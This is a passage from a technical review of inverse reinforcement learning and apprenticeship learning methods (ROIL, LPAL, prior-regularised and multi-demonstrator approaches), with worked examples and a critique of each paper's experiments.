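1. For each feature i, find the highest total Hᵢ and the lowest total Lᵢ that any consistent policy can reach. This takes 2k planning problems.
2. Minimise t over t and the consistent occupancy measures x, subject to t ≥ Hᵢ − μᵢ(x) and t ≥ μᵢ(x) − Lᵢ for every feature.

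An occupancy measure is consistent if it satisfies the flow constraints and, in every demonstrated state s, has x(s, a) = 0 for each action a that the expert did not take. ROIL aims for the middle of the range that each feature can take across consistent occupancy measures. If all states are demonstrated, only the expert's policy is consistent, so ROIL recovers it regardless of how often each state appears in the data.

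With nonnegative weights, the Lᵢ constraints would disappear. The program would then be the same as LPAL's, except that Hᵢ would replace the expert's estimated total and the learner could not change a demonstrated action. This restriction can reduce what ROIL's learner earns. In the one-state car example, a single demonstration of c fixes the policy, so the learner earns 3, although taking a and b equally often would earn 6.

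Doko and colleagues also give an example in which ROIL does worse. From the starting state, one action leads to a state that pays 1 per step forever, and another leads to a state that costs 1 per step. All the demonstrations come from the good state. ROIL ignores how often each state appears in the data, so it has no reason to prefer either action and tosses a coin. With γ = 0.9, the expert earns 9 and ROIL earns 0 on average. LPAL sees that the expert spent its time in the good state and goes there. (If the designer knew the sign of the single feature, both methods would choose correctly.)

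When the visit frequencies are approximately right, ROIL can use them by considering only policies whose feature totals are close to those in the data. Its loss is then at most the estimation error plus the distance allowed between the feature totals, which is essentially the same guarantee as LPAL's.

The experiments on a 40 × 40 grid used datasets of up to 10,000 samples and averaged each result over ten runs. One set of data followed the expert, and the other paired states visited by a randomly acting agent with the expert's action in each. LPAL performed very well on the first set but did not reliably improve with more data on the second, while ROIL worked well on both. ROIL was too cautious with small datasets. A variant called ROIL-P did much better by sampling weight vectors and keeping the 10% under which the expert looked closest to optimal.

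The paper reports these results as curves and does not test LPAL with recalculated visits. The largest datasets averaged about six samples per state, so they may well have included the expert's action in most states. The experiments therefore establish that counting visits in such data is a mistake, but not that the maximin objective is at fault.

### A prior guess at the reward

When the expert is suboptimal, the demonstrations may fit many reward functions about equally well, and LPAL's dual returns an arbitrary one of the worst-case weight vectors. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, by Junca and Leiva, uses a prior guess r̂ to choose among them. Written with rewards instead of costs, the problem is

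minimise over r: κ‖r − r̂‖² + [the highest value of any policy under r − the expert's value under r].

The first term keeps the reward close to the guess, and the second favours rewards under which the expert looks nearly optimal. The number κ sets their relative importance. If κ = 0 and r must be a weighted average of k known features, this problem is the dual of LPAL.

Junca and Leiva drop the restriction to known features and let the reward of each state-action pair be anything from −1 to 1. With κ = 0, a reward of 0 everywhere is then a solution, and the best policy against the adversary copies the expert exactly. For positive κ, the learner's side of the problem shows what the guess adds. As long as the limits on r don't bind, the learner maximises

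r̂·(x − x_E) − ‖x − x_E‖²/(4κ),

where x and x_E are occupancy measures scaled to add up to 1. The learner tries to improve on the expert under the guessed reward and pays a penalty for departing from the expert's visits.

In the car example, suppose the expert always takes c and the guess is that speed and safety matter equally. With κ = 1, the learner takes a and b 20% of the time each, and its policy is worth 4.2 under the guessed reward. From κ = 2.5 upwards, it never takes c and its policy is worth 6. Because copying the expert always scores 0, the learner can't do worse than the expert under the guessed reward, but it can under the true reward. For example, if the guess is that only speed matters but in fact only safety does, a learner with a large κ always takes a and does 1 worse than the expert. By contrast, LPAL's margin of 3 holds for every allowed weighting.

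The paper solves the problem by stochastic mirror descent, like the unregularised method of Kamoutsi and colleagues, but without their compression. The number of steps is of order κ²|S|³|A|²/ε² when this term dominates, so doubling the number of states multiplies the number of steps by eight.

Its main experiment concerns a shop that can stock up to 15 units and faces random demand with a mean of about 10. The table shows the three numbers that determine the reward:

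| | Order cost | Holding cost | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 3 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Costs for which the expert is optimal | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Prior guess | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Learned, with κ = 0.1 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 14.1 |

The optimal policy restocks to 14 units, and the learner's policy differed only at the five highest stock levels. The learned order cost was much closer to the true value than the guess was, but the learned holding cost was slightly further away, because the expert behaved as if storage were expensive.

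The objective alone does not easily explain the quality of the policy. Under the guessed costs, the standard formula for this type of inventory problem gives a best policy that restocks to 12 units, while the expert restocks to 7. A compromise between them would not normally restock to 14. In another test, which used the true costs as the guess, the learner beat the expert at every κ from 0 to 0.5. But the exact solution at κ = 0 is the expert's own policy, so the improvement there, at least, must have come from the solver's approximations.

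The paper also compares its approach with a version restricted to weighted averages of three known features, using an optimal expert and κ = 0. Results were similar for small problems, but the unrestricted version did better as the number of states grew. Both versions can match an optimal expert exactly, so this difference too reflects the solver more than the objective.

In a grid world with obstacles, a guess that marked only half the obstacles and half the goals made the learned reward more accurate. Weak regularisation hardly changed the policy from the one learned at κ = 0, while strong regularisation could make the learner overlook obstacles that the guess had left out. Junca and Leiva leave open how to choose κ.

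Syed and Schapire's guarantee covers every allowed weight vector, so an ambiguous reward does not weaken it. Ambiguity matters more when policies tie, as in LPAL, or when a designer wants to reuse the learned reward elsewhere.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, by Kim and colleagues, narrows down the reward by combining demonstrators who are all suboptimal. The user states how far each one may be from optimal. A reward r is feasible if, for every demonstrator j with occupancy measure xⱼ and stated limit εⱼ, some v satisfies

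Σ α(s)v(s) − Σ r(s, a)xⱼ(s, a) ≤ εⱼ,

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)v(s′) for every pair (s, a).

The second line also appears in LPAL's dual, and the same v can be used for all the demonstrators. Because these conditions are linear, the maximin problem of Huang's group can also be written as a single linear program, about twice the size of LPAL's, when the transition probabilities are known.

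In the car example, suppose one driver always takes a, another always takes b, and each is known to be within 2 of optimal. The first driver's bound implies that the weight on speed is at least 0.375, and the second driver's bound implies that it is at most 0.625. A third driver, who always takes c and is known to be within 3.5 of optimal, is worse than the others under all the remaining weights but still narrows the range to between 0.4375 and 0.5625. If the user had stated a limit of 2.5 for this driver, no weights would have remained.

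Kim and colleagues prove that the feasible set can come close to the set of rewards that make the true optimal policy optimal. This happens if some average of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their stated limits are small. It can also happen when no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that the limits are nearly exact and every seriously wrong reward is excluded by at least one demonstrator's limit.

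They tested the second case on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the optimal policy fell short of the best possible score under the recovered reward, so 0 would be perfect. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. For maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fits one reward to all the data, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

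Many rewards usually remain feasible, including a constant one. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that maximises the demonstrators' average lead over a baseline policy they assume is poor. LPAL's adversary instead chooses the reward under which the learner does worst relative to the expert. Kim and colleagues' method therefore gives a reward that separates good behaviour from bad, but it gives no guarantee for the other feasible rewards.

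They also applied it to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which had to solve arithmetic problems by calling five tools. Each demonstrator used one tool correctly and made errors with the rest. The learned scoring model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one in 64% of cases with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, worse than the 50% expected from a model that scored all answers equally. The experiment measured only how well the scoring model ranked answers, not how well a language model trained on those rankings would perform.

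Users will rarely know how far each demonstrator is from optimal. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. Such monitoring requires a way to judge performance, which a designer without a reward function may not have.
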